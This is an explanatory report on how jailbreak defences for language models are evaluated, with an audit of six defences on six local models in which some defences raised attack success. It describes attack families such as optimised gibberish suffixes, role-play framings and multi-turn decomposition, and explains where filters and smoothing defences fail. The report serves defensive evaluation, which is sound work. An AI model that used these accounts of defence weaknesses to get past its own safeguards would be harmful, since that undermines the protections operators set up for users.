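# Jailbreak defences that help in some cases and hurt in others: how to report and aggregate the results

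## What a defence evaluation measures and how a defence can raise attack success

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation designed to make a language model give harmful output it would normally refuse, such as working malware or weapon instructions. Developers train chat models to refuse such requests, but the training leaves gaps. A jailbreak defence is anything an operator adds to close those gaps, such as a filter in front of the model, a stricter system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before the user's first message), further training, or a check on the answer. Researchers mostly grade a defence by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked requests for which a judge decides that the model gave the harmful output. The judge may be a human, a classifier or another language model.

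An effective defence should lower the attack success rate (ASR). Sometimes, though, the same defence lowers ASR on one model and raises it on another, or stops one kind of attack and makes another easier. A single average over such results can look good even when the defence leaves some users less protected than before.

### Attacks and the places where a defence can sit

Attacks differ in which features a defence can detect. One family appends an optimised suffix to a harmful request. The best-known of these attacks, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses a model's own gradients to search for a string of tokens that makes the model comply, and the result usually looks like gibberish. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a reference model, and ordinary prose scores far below 1,000. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites a measurement in which nearly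 90% of GCG strings scored above 1,000.

Role-play and other fluent framings contain no improbable string like a GCG suffix. A typical prompt from the collection that Pratap and colleagues used describes plane-crash survivors, among them a pharmacologist and a weapons manufacturer, who must answer whatever a village asks them or die. The harmful intent lies in the meaning of the whole story, so a defender cannot remove it by deleting a short passage. Multi-turn decomposition spreads the goal over several messages, each of which may be harmless when read alone. A filter that looks for improbable text can catch a GCG suffix but not the village story, so any table of results has to list the attack type.

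*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) divides the path from training to final answer into six stages at which a defence can act. For interpreting results, the stage matters less than whether the defence is a gate or a transforming defence, which the last column of the table shows. A gate can only block a prompt or an answer and never alters the model's input. A transforming defence changes the prompt, the context or the model itself, so it can make the answer safer or more harmful.

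| Stage | What the defence does | Example | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Changes the model's weights | Safety fine-tuning | Transforming |
| Input guard | Blocks suspicious prompts | Perplexity filter | Gate |
| Input modification | Rewrites the prompt or adds instructions | Paraphrasing, safety system prompt | Transforming |
| Inference | Steers the model while it generates | Altered decoding | Transforming |
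| Output refinement | Revises or rejects the answer | Second model as editor | Transforming where it rewrites |
| Output guard | Blocks harmful answers | Guard model such as LlamaGuard | Gate |

Output refinement fits the scheme least well. An editor model does not change the prompt, but it replaces the target model's response with its own text, which is not guaranteed to be safer.

### From one rate to a table of cells

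For a model m, an attack type a and a defence d, tested on n harmful requests, the rate is

ASR(m, a, d) = (requests for which the judge finds the harmful output) / n

Each combination of model, attack and defence is a cell with its own ASR. A study of six models, three attack types and five defences has 90 cells, plus 18 measurements without any defence. Those 18 are the baselines: the same model under the same attack, undefended. With ∅ for "no defence", the change in a cell is

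Δ(m, a, d) = ASR(m, a, d) − ASR(m, a, ∅)

A cell with a negative Δ is a gain, and one with a positive Δ is a regression. The sign is a convention, and *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) uses nearly the same notation but subtracts in the opposite order, so a positive number there means a safer model.

Suppose an evaluator tests one defence on two models under one attack.

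| | No defence | With defence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 30% | −30 points |
| Model B | 10% | 20% | +10 points |
| Mean | 35% | 25% | −10 points |

A paper could truthfully report that the defence cut average ASR from 35% to 25%. An operator who installed the defence on model B because of that result would double the number of successful attacks. Model B's ASR could even rise to 39%, almost four times its baseline, and the mean would still fall, because the 30-point reduction on model A outweighs any increase of less than 30 points on model B.

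Published results for ordinary defences show the same pattern as the two-model example on a smaller scale, with the average improving while one case gets worse. In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested defences on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes images as well as text, with two sets of harmful queries. They report the defence success rate, for which higher is better. One defence has the model analyse the intention behind a query before answering. Its mean success rate over the four combinations of model and query set is 16%, against 15% without a defence (own calculation), but the rate for the larger model on one query set falls from 30% to 26%. Preference training, which teaches the model from pairs of better and worse answers, raises the mean to 20% (own calculation) but lowers the rate for one combination from 10% to 8%. These drops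 of four and two points may be noise.

### Why a gate cannot raise attack success and a transforming defence can

Suppose a gate is applied to a fixed list of attack prompts and the undefended model's answers to them. For each prompt, s = 1 if the judge counts the answer as harmful and s = 0 otherwise, while g = 1 if the gate lets the exchange through and g = 0 if it blocks it. The attack succeeds against the defended system only when both are 1, so the new outcome is s × g, which is never larger than s. A flip is a single prompt whose outcome changes when the defence is turned on. A gate can cause flips from harmful to safe but not from safe to harmful, so ASR over the whole list can only fall or stay the same.

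*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), which proposes a detector that reads the model's internal activations, builds the same bound into its metric. It defines evasion ASR as ASR × (1 − TPR), where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of jailbreaks that the detector flags. An attack that succeeds 40% of the time against a detector with a TPR of 75% has an evasion ASR of 10%. If the detector flags nothing, the figure stays at 40%. (The product gives the exact joint probability only if the detector catches successful and unsuccessful attacks equally often, but the ceiling holds either way.)

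If a table still shows a higher ASR behind a gate, the answers were not held fixed, the judge labelled them differently, or the software did something besides gating, such as cutting long prompts short or dropping failed runs from the count.

Changing answers are the likeliest suspect, because chat models normally sample their output at random and the same prompt can draw a refusal today and an answer tomorrow. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much that randomness can matter. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B in their original wording, with no jailbreak at all. With one response per request, an evaluator model found no successes. When they drew 100 responses per request at the default temperature of a common local server, the same evaluator found at least one success for half of the requests. A second single draw would move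 the rate far less than that, since the 50% counts any hit in a hundred. The general relation for independent tries with success probability p is

P(at least one success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

and with p at 1% it gives about 60% after 90 tries. So a test harness that retries in the defended condition and not in the baseline could produce a regression out of nothing.

An evaluator can easily rule out resampling by saving the undefended answers and running the gate over the saved text. This works for single prompts but less well for conversations, because a gate that blocks the second message and lets the exchange continue changes the history the model reads at the third message.

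A transforming defence has no such ceiling. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) describes a defence that rewrites prompts by rule. The defence turns the prompt p into p′ = T(p), and the model M returns M(p′) instead of M(p), so the response can be harmful even when M(p) is not. A rewrite may remove the trick that made the attack work, but it may also put the request into words that the model has not learned to refuse. Pratap and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the increases in attack success they measured under paraphrasing. They present the explanation as consistent with their results, but did not test it separately.

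Interventions on the model itself can also make attacks more successful. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reports tests of add-ons that steer a model at inference time, some derived from a written constitution of principles and others from a control corpus. The control add-ons lowered defence success against attacks such as partial translation and code formatting at every context length tested, although they would be expected to have no effect. The paper connects this result with earlier evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour.

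Work on refusal probabilities suggests how a single change can produce both gains and regressions. Long and colleagues asked a model to classify queries as ones to refuse or to answer, and measured the probability it assigned to refusal. System-prompt reminders and safety training raised the average probability for both harmful and benign queries. The average can rise even when the probability falls for some prompts, and a small fall is enough to turn a refusal into an answer if the prompt was just above the refusal threshold. If a model refuses nearly every prompt with high probability, few prompts are near that threshold. This would explain why a defence has no effect on one model but raises attack success on another, though it remains a conjecture until someone tracks the probabilities for each prompt.

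### When two success rates can be compared

Every Δ is a comparison of two ASRs, and it inherits whatever is wrong with either. The fullest account of what makes such a comparison sound comes from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They borrow from statistics the difference between an estimate, which is the number a study obtains, and an estimand, which is the quantity the number is meant to estimate. For a jailbreak test, three things fix the estimand:

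- the success criterion, that is, which outputs really count as undesirable;
- the distribution of goals, meaning the population of harmful requests from which the test set is a sample;
- the attack conditions, such as the attacker's access, resources and information.

The last part of the definition of attack success rate (ASR) is the rule for turning several tries at a goal into one verdict. Despite its name, ASR is the share of goals that an attacker reaches, not the share of attempts that succeed, so a looser rule raises the rate even if the model hasn't changed.

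From this they derive two conditions for a valid comparison of ASRs. Conceptual coherence requires that the two estimands be worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that each ASR measure its own estimand accurately. The first condition is necessary, and the two together are sufficient. They give the analogy of a drug trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a flaw that no sample size can fix.

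Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of such a comparison comes from an earlier paper, which reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 89% for an attack called Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG on the same Llama 2 model. GCG used one response per request, while Generation Exploitation used 392, eight from each of 49 decoding settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising. A request with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 requests without any jailbreak to the 7B version of Llama 2, and sampling 50 responses to each at a high temperature gave an ASR of 83%.

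A defence evaluation is coherent when the defended and undefended runs use the same requests, number of tries and kind of attacker. The kind of attacker is the easiest to overlook. *AlcaTRAz* distinguishes attackers who know that a defence is in place from those who don't, but its experiments replay fixed attack prompts and so measure only the unaware kind. Pratap and colleagues make the same restriction. A low ASR from a replayed list therefore estimates how often people who copy prompts from the internet would succeed, and is weak evidence about someone who rewrites a prompt until it gets past the defence.

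An evaluation can be invalid because the judge's error rate may differ between models, or because the requests were badly chosen. Among 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a well-known benchmark, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of the policy it was meant to test, seven borderline and two not violations at all. When a prompt is harmless, a refusal still counts as a gain for the defence and an answer as a regression.

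### Compared with what, averaged over what, for whose decision

Even if every result in a table is sound, the table needs a summary, and its writer has to decide what to compare the results with, what to average over, and whose decision the summary should inform.

The word "baseline" has several meanings in jailbreak research. In papers about attacks, it often means the plain harmful request without a jailbreak. Luo and Han found that a persona prompt on GPT-4o succeeded for none of the goals, while the plain request succeeded for 7%. In papers about defences, the baseline may be another defence. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of adding worked examples to two kinds of safety prompt. With a prompt that assigns the model a role ("You are a safe AI assistant"), the examples raised the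 safety rate by 2.0% on average. With a prompt that sets safe answers as a task, they lowered it by 6.6% on average and by as much as 21.2%. Both figures are relative to the system prompt alone. An operator who already uses a task prompt therefore has reason to leave the examples out, but the results don't show whether the prompt and examples together are worse than no defence.

A mean ASR can hide large differences between models. One attack in Luo and Han's table has a mean ASR of 59% over six models, but reaches 100% on three of them and 2% on another, so the mean describes none of the six. Reporting results by model may still not be enough, because ASR also depends on the system prompt. Helm and colleagues gave one small model, Gemma 3 4B, 100 different system prompts and found undefended ASRs from 22% to 80%. A table row labelled only with the model's name reports one value from that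 range. The simple mean also weights every cell equally, whether a model has ten users or ten million, while other averages weight the cells differently.

The right weighting depends on who has to act on the results. A vendor that ships one defence to many customers may reasonably care about the mean over their models. An operator with a single model needs the row for that model. If the study did not include it, the mean is a weak substitute, because Helm and colleagues found that the more differently two models behave, the less a defence tuned on one helps the other. The operator also has to consider the effect on ordinary users. In the same study, the models used to tune the defence answered 73% of harmless test prompts without it and 41% with it, as judged by keywords. Luo and Han recommend different defences for people who prioritise security, answer quality or memory use. Pratap and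 colleagues, writing for operators who run models on their own machines, advise them to "measure in both directions" and to report every cell above its baseline as a result in its own right.

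## Six defences on six local models: eleven of thirty cells above baseline

People who run open-weight models on their own machines don't have the moderation that comes with a commercial service. If they add a jailbreak defence, it is usually a wrapper that inspects or alters the prompt. Researchers developed most of these wrappers against machine-generated attacks such as GCG suffixes. Pratap and colleagues tested six of them against the kind of prompt users share, mostly fluent role-play and hypothetical scenarios.

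The six models have 14 to 35 billion parameters and come from Google DeepMind (Gemma 4), DeepSeek (R1), Microsoft (Phi-4), IBM (Granite 4.1), the Allen Institute (OLMo 3.1) and Alibaba (Qwen 3.6). All ran on one workstation through Ollama, a program for serving models locally, with its default settings. For the single-turn tests, the team used 100 prompts. Most came from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord, and the team wrote the rest.

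The study has 13,800 records, of which 6,000 are multi-turn conversations for the sixth defence. The other 7,800 are spread unevenly, because each model has 100 undefended conversations but 200 under Semantic Smoothing, and two of the defences ran at several settings. Llama-Guard-3, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, labelled whether each response complied with the harmful request. Three people checked a subset of these labels and settled their disagreements by majority vote. The paper doesn't give the size of the subset or the number of labels they overruled.

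Before looking at the results, the team wrote down the assumption behind each defence and the pattern they expected if the attacks violated it. The single-turn results below are ASRs in per cent, with the change from each model's baseline in brackets.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-Check | Self-Denoised Smoothing | Semantic Smoothing | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
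| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 4 (+4) | 0 | 0 | 5 (+5) |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 4 (+4) | 11 (+11) | 0 | 1.5 (+1.5) | 1.2 (+1.2) |
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 (+14) | 20 (−4) | 36 (+12) | 32 (+8) | 11 (−13) |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 (−7) | 43 (−13) | 28 (−28) | 62.5 (+6.5) | 52 (−4) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 1 (+1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 (+1.84) | 13.16 (−0.17) | 10.66 (−2.67) | 16.00 (+2.67) | 11.53 (−1.80) |

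### SmoothLLM: character noise and a vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is based on the observation that changing one character in ten of a GCG suffix usually stops it from working. The defence makes N copies of the prompt and randomly replaces a share q of the characters in each. The model answers every copy, and a classifier labels each answer as a jailbreak or not. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, the user receives one of them; otherwise, the user receives one of the safe answers.

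Let α be the chance that one altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. The chance that the defence returns a safe answer is then

P(safe) = Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

With ten copies, the result is above 99.9% when α is 0.9 and 15% when α is 0.3 (own calculations). To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack is a "k-unstable" suffix, meaning one that stops working once at least k of its characters change.

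A role-play prompt has no such suffix, and a few wrong letters do not change what the story means. Pratap and colleagues therefore predicted that α would be close to zero, that the vote would reproduce the undefended model's behaviour, and that ASR would be at or above the baseline. They ran SmoothLLM with ten copies and 10% noise. ASR stayed at zero on three models, rose by 4 points on DeepSeek and 14 on Phi-4, and fell by 7 on Granite.

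The prediction explains why the defence might do nothing, but not why there was a rise of 14 points. The paper hypothesises that character noise leaves the request intelligible but disturbs the surface wording on which the model's refusals depend, so a request close to the refusal threshold gets through. If so, more noise should make borderline models worse, but the team did not test this by varying the noise level.

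Earlier evidence suggests that fluent prompts are not generally immune to character noise. In the PAIR attack, one model keeps rewriting a readable prompt until the target model complies. Robey and colleagues found that SmoothLLM halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5.

They also describe a judging error that could produce a false rise in jailbreaks. At high noise levels, a model often replied that the question was a string of unrelated words, and several judges count that reply as a jailbreak. Their example uses a different judge and 20% noise, twice the level in the audit. Llama-Guard-3 may not make this mistake, but the human check covered only an unspecified subset of labels, so it cannot rule the mistake out.

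The vote itself is another possible cause. The undefended baseline in the audit is a single response per prompt, while SmoothLLM decides by ten. Suppose the noise had no effect at all and the model answered each copy independently. The vote would still change the success rate, as this calculation (own) shows:

| Chance that one response is a jailbreak | Chance after a vote of 10 (at least 6 needed) | Chance after a vote of 7 (at least 4 needed) |
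|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 40% | 17% | 29% |
| 60% | 63% | 71% |
| 80% | 97% | 97% |

Voting makes a prompt's usual outcome almost certain, whether that outcome is success or failure. A model's total can therefore go up or down depending on how success rates are distributed across its prompts. The audit has no control that applies the same voting rule to ten unaltered copies of each prompt, which would separate the effect of the noise from that of the vote. Nguyen and colleagues recommend matched response budgets for this kind of comparison, after finding that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks.

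### Semantic Smoothing: rewriting the request

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou et al., 2024) keeps the copies and the vote but replaces the character noise with rewriting. The model corrects the prompt's spelling, changes its verbs to the past tense, substitutes synonyms, translates it, summarises it, paraphrases it or converts it to a formatted document. A small trained network chooses among the seven rewrites for each prompt, because a spelling check breaks up a GCG suffix but doesn't change a well-written story.

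Pratap and colleagues argue that when an attack is fluent, a rewrite that preserves its meaning also preserves the harmful request. They predicted that ASR would be at or above the baseline on every model, and it was. The rate rose on DeepSeek, Phi-4 and Granite, and 192 of 1,200 conversations overall ended in a jailbreak. As they also predicted, the votes on a given prompt tended to be nearly all safe or nearly all jailbroken. They attribute the rise to wording that the model has not learned to refuse, but this explanation is again untested. One could test it by checking which of the seven rewrites produced the additional successes.

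Ji and colleagues had argued the opposite about one of the rewrites, suggesting that a summary can remove the fictional setting that misleads the model. When they let PAIR attack the defended Vicuna directly, summarising alone reduced the attack's success from 76% to 38%. Their printed example is less clear-cut. The original prompt asks for help with mail fraud in a world where crime is legal and untraceable, and the summary drops that world but still opens with a character in a fictional story.

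The two studies may not have tested the same version of the defence. In the same PAIR test on Vicuna, the trained selector reduced ASR to 34%, while choosing randomly among the rewrites reduced it only to 58%. The audit's configuration lists seven rewritten copies but no trained selector.

### Self-Denoised Smoothing: masking words and filling them in

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, took a different approach to the problem that noisy text confuses the model. Their software hides some of the words at random, has the same model fill in the gaps, and then asks the model to answer the completed text. It does this for several copies of the text and takes a majority vote. If it hides more than about 60% of the words, it deletes the masks instead of filling them in, because guessing so many words would change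 the meaning.

In the audit, the software masked 30% of each prompt and made seven copies. Pratap and colleagues predicted that the model would rebuild the attack from what remained, since restoring the persona is the most natural way to complete a damaged persona prompt. They state that the visible 70% determines the missing 30% "almost deterministically". Comparing the filled-in prompts with the originals would settle this claim, but the paper reports no such comparison.

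The results also only partly fit the explanation. If the model had restored the attack faithfully, Granite's rate should have stayed near 56%, but it fell to 28%. The paper explains the drop by saying that masking sometimes removes enough of the role-play to help Granite. With that addition, the explanation could account for either a rise or a fall.

Of the 600 runs under this defence, 43 ended in software errors, and the reported rates cover only the runs that finished. The paper does not break the errors down by model. If they were spread evenly, each model would have about seven, too few to produce a fall of 28 points.

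### Two defences that can only block

Erase-and-Check, introduced in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), is a gate. In its simplest form, a safety filter checks the prompt, then the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. The defence rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. When an attacker appends up to d tokens to a harmful request, one of these versions is the original request, so the defence is guaranteed to catch the attack whenever the filter would have caught the plain request. With Llama 2 as the filter, this guaranteed detection of 92% of harmful prompts against any such suffix, and the defence passed 97% of safe prompts when d was 20.

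A role-play prompt contains no plain request that trimming the end would expose. Pratap and colleagues therefore predicted that ASR would not depend on how much the software erased, and that all the shortened versions of a prompt would receive the same verdict. When they erased 10%, 30% and 50% of each prompt, ASR was 13.16% each time, and none of the 1,800 records contained mixed verdicts. The data support that diagnosis for this defence, but the exact match also suggests that the software scored one set of answers three times, because fresh answers would probably have varied a little.

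In 283 records every shortened version of the prompt counted as unsafe, yet 91 of these records were successful jailbreaks. The rule set by Kumar and colleagues rejects a prompt if even one shortened version is unsafe, so it should have blocked all 91. Either "unsafe" here means something other than the filter's verdict, or the software did not apply the rule as published.

The perplexity filter is also a gate. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, scored prompts with GPT-2, a small older model. For a prompt of n tokens the perplexity is

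PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) Σ log P(x_t | x_1 … x_(t−1)) )

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues set the threshold at the highest score of any plain harmful request in their test set. They also tried the filter on windows of ten tokens, to catch short bursts of gibberish in long prompts. Both versions caught nearly every GCG prompt. Before the audit, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a study of malicious instructions hidden in e-mails, had already reported that perplexity filtering worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable strings but poorly against one that writes readable text.

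Pratap and colleagues therefore predicted almost no detections. The detector flagged none of their 3,000 records at any of five thresholds and missed all 346 successful jailbreaks.

The perplexity detector never fired, yet ASR rose by 5 points on Gemma and 1.2 on DeepSeek, and fell by 13 on Phi-4 and 4 on Granite. The paper mentions that a token-ratio heuristic "filtered" another 803 records but does not explain what happened to them. If the software blocked those prompts, that could explain the two falls but not the rises, because blocking a prompt cannot make a jailbreak succeed. If the software did not block them, the whole perplexity column is a second undefended run, and repeating the measurement changed Phi-4's ASR by 13 points, almost as much as the 14-point rise attributed to SmoothLLM.

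Erase-and-Check has the same problem on three models. Five of the eleven regressions are in the columns of the two gates. Resampled answers, judge errors or software faults are more likely to have caused these five than the design of the defences (own inference).

### What the means conceal

Self-Denoised Smoothing has the lowest mean ASR in the table, 10.66% against 13.33% without a defence. ASR fell 28 points on Granite and rose 12 points on Phi-4, and the other four models contributed nothing to the improvement. Someone who runs Phi-4 and chose the defence with the lowest mean would have raised ASR from 24% to 36%.

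The mean for Erase-and-Check hides more movement. It fell by only 0.17 points, but five of the six models changed. Granite and Phi-4 improved by a combined 17 points, while Gemma, DeepSeek and OLMo worsened by a combined 16.

Counting cells avoids that kind of cancellation. Pratap and colleagues count the eleven regressions. The gains and unchanged cells below were counted for this report from their table.

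| Defence | Kind | Worse | Better | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | Transforming | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Semantic Smoothing | Transforming | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Transforming | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Erase-and-Check | Gate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Perplexity filter | Gate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All | | 11 | 6 | 13 |

A count also leaves out the size of each change, so the 1-point rise on OLMo and the 28-point fall on Granite count equally. Self-Denoised Smoothing therefore comes out neutral by count, with one model worse and one better, although it has the best mean of the five.

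The paper's text also wrongly calls the 14-point rise on Phi-4 the largest single-turn effect in the study, and its closing advice repeats that the largest effect is an increase. The fall on Granite under Self-Denoised Smoothing is twice as large. The text also gives Phi-4's best result as 20% under Erase-and-Check, although the table shows 11% under the perplexity filter. The 14-point rise is still the largest increase, with a p-value of about 0.03 before any correction for the 30 comparisons.

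### The floor effect

The attack success rate rose in eleven cells and fell in six, but this comparison is biased towards making the defences look harmful. Gemma, DeepSeek, OLMo and Qwen refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so their attack success rates started at zero and a defence could only leave them unchanged or raise them. This floor effect applies to 20 of the 30 cells.

| Baseline | Cells | Worse | Better | Unchanged |
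|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (four models) | 20 | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| Above zero (Phi-4 and Granite) | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Among the cells that could have either improved or got worse, six improved and four got worse, by our count. Regressions outnumber improvements overall mostly because some models had no room to improve.

A baseline of zero also means that random variation can only appear as an increase. A model that answers 1% of the prompts in the long run has a 37% chance of refusing all 100 in a single run. In a second run it has a 63% chance of answering at least one, and the table would then show a regression even if nothing had changed (own calculation). Pratap and colleagues describe the increases on the four resistant models as entirely defence-induced because those models refused everything without a defence. One undefended run of 100 prompts is not enough to establish that. Five of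 the seven increases on these models are also in the gate columns.

An increase in attack success from a zero baseline still matters to an operator. If DeepSeek really answers 11% of attacks with Erase-and-Check and none without it, the defence has created a weakness in a model that had none on these prompts. No defence can lower a rate that is already zero, so there are no gains on the same model to weigh against such increases.

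A baseline of zero weakens some of the advance predictions. For SmoothLLM and Semantic Smoothing, the prediction was a rate at or above the baseline, which is guaranteed for a model that starts at zero. Only Phi-4 and Granite could have contradicted it. Both matched the prediction under Semantic Smoothing. Under SmoothLLM, Phi-4 matched it but Granite's rate fell below its baseline, although the fall was not statistically significant.

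Earlier papers on these defences had the opposite bias. For their transfer tests of Self-Denoised Smoothing, Ji and colleagues collected prompts that had already jailbroken the undefended Vicuna model and replayed them with the defence on. Undefended ASR was therefore 100%, and the defence could only lower it or leave it unchanged. Some of the drop would probably have appeared without a defence, because a prompt that worked once may fail on a second try. They also ran PAIR directly against the defended model. The undefended model refused 28% of the attacks, and the defended model refused between 58% and 68%, depending on how many words the defence masked.

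The Semantic Smoothing paper has an adaptive test with more cells, in which the attack again runs directly against each defended model. It covers 16 defences and variants under five combinations of model and attack, with undefended rates from 16% to 90%. One of these 80 cells is above its baseline (own count). In that cell, translation raised ASR on Llama 2 from 36% to 40%, an increase of two requests out of 50, under AutoDAN, an attack that refines hand-written jailbreaks. The audit found eleven regressions in 30 cells. The two studies used different attacks, models and software, so the floor accounts for only part of that gap.

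### The multi-turn column has no baseline

The sixth defence is a conversation monitor, which the team tested against multi-turn decomposition. After each of four turns, the monitor scores the conversation so far, adds up the evidence and raises an alarm once the total crosses a threshold. Mean ASR in this test was 42.10%, and the paper's table lists the change from baseline as +28.8 points.

That figure is the rate for multi-turn attacks with the monitor on minus the rate for single-turn prompts with no defence. Both the attack and the defence changed, and the study has no multi-turn run without the monitor, so the 28.8 points cannot be attributed to the defence. Pratap and colleagues warn that the column's absolute values are not comparable with those in the other columns, but their table still includes the difference.

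The monitor flagged 306 of the 2,526 successful jailbreaks, about 12%. If every one of those alarms had come in time to stop the attack, ASR would have been roughly 37.0% instead of 42.1% (own calculation). The monitor also flagged 523 conversations that did not end in a jailbreak. The paper counts these as false alarms, but in some of them the monitor may have stopped an attack that would otherwise have succeeded. Only matching runs without the monitor could show which ones.

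DeepSeek refused every single-turn prompt, but 75.7% of the multi-turn conversations with it ended in a jailbreak. The jailbreak rate rose from zero to 34.9% for Qwen and from zero to 21.0% for Gemma, while OLMo's stayed at 5.0%. On single-turn prompts, Pratap and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defence, because the four resistant models without any wrapper did better than Phi-4 or Granite with one. This ranking did not carry over to multi-turn attacks.

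### Advice to operators, and what the audit did not measure

Pratap and colleagues turn their method into four checks for anyone about to install a wrapper. The operator should first write down what the defence assumes about an attack, then work out whether its settings make the promised guarantee possible. With five copies, for example, even a unanimous safe vote gives a lower confidence limit of only 48% (own calculation from their formula). Certification requires more than 50%, which takes at least six copies.

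The remaining checks are to report cells above the baseline as "first-class results" and to test at least one multi-turn attack. The first applies even if chance produced several of the eleven cells, because readers can judge whether it did only if the cells are published.

The audit replayed fixed prompts, so its rates may understate, possibly by a wide margin, how often an attacker who adapts to the defence would succeed. In tests by Ji and colleagues, AutoDAN prompts written for the undefended Vicuna succeeded 2% of the time against Erase-and-Check, but AutoDAN succeeded 60% of the time when it attacked the defended model directly.

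The audit also did not measure how often the single-turn defences interfere with harmless requests, and frequent interference may outweigh a gain in safety. In the same tests by Ji and colleagues, Vicuna satisfied 46.8% of the constraints in a set of ordinary instructions with no defence, 22.9% with Erase-and-Check, and 18.7% with the character-swapping version of SmoothLLM. Jain and colleagues found that their perplexity filter flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts, which they considered too many for a filter that discards the prompts it flags.

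## Testing the thirty cells: which regressions exceed chance

An attack success rate measured on 100 prompts would differ somewhat on a second run, even with the same model and defence. Before blaming a defence for a regression, an evaluator needs to know how large a gap chance alone could produce. Pratap and colleagues tested whether the gap exceeded chance in a few of their thirty single-turn cells, and their published rates allow rough tests of the rest.

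### The largest rise: Phi-4 under SmoothLLM

Phi-4 complied with 24 of 100 attacks without a defence and 38 of 100 under SmoothLLM. The standard error of a rate describes how far it typically strays from its long-run value. For a rate p from n prompts it is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates the standard error of the difference between two separate runs by adding the squares of their standard errors and taking the square root. Here the standard errors are 4.3 and 4.9 points, which gives 6.5 points for the difference. The 95% interval is 14 ± 1.96 × 6.5, or 1.3 to 26.7 points (own calculation). SmoothLLM might barely change Phi-4's rate, or it might double it.

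Pratap and colleagues report a chi-squared value of 4.58 for this cell and a p-value of about 0.03. If SmoothLLM made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in about three of every hundred repetitions. That would be fair evidence if they had picked this cell in advance, but they measured thirty cells and then singled out the largest rise. Thirty tests at the 5% level can produce one or two false alarms even when no defence has any effect.

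The Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so each cell needs a p-value of at most 0.05 / 30 = 0.0017. Phi-4's p-value is far above that, and would exceed even the 0.025 threshold for two tests. The matching interval runs from −6 to +34 points (own calculation). Pratap and colleagues state that they did not adjust for the number of cells.

Two other corrections are less strict. Holm's procedure compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings among the results declared significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies either to every comparison in a study, including those the user might not want to report.

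The table lists the eleven regressions by p-value (own calculations). Where the baseline is zero, the p-value comes from Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts better than chi-squared.

| Cell | No defence → defence | Change in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Erase-and-Check | 0/100 → 11/100 | +11 | 0.0007 |
| Phi-4, SmoothLLM | 24/100 → 38/100 | +14 | 0.03 |
| Gemma, perplexity filter | 0/100 → 5/100 | +5 | 0.06 |
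| Phi-4, Self-Denoised Smoothing | 24/100 → 36/100 | +12 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek, SmoothLLM | 0/100 → 4/100 | +4 | 0.12 |
| Gemma, Erase-and-Check | 0/100 → 4/100 | +4 | 0.12 |
| Phi-4, Semantic Smoothing | 24/100 → 64/200 | +8 | 0.15 |
| Granite, Semantic Smoothing | 56/100 → 125/200 | +6.5 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek, Semantic Smoothing | 0/100 → 3/200 | +1.5 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek, perplexity filter | 0/100 → 6/500 | +1.2 | 0.60 |
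| OLMo, Erase-and-Check | 0/100 → 1/100 | +1 | 1.00 |

Among the regressions, only DeepSeek under Erase-and-Check meets the Bonferroni threshold. Among the six gains, only Granite's 28-point fall under Self-Denoised Smoothing meets it, with a p-value of about 0.00006. The Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg procedures select the same two of the thirty cells.

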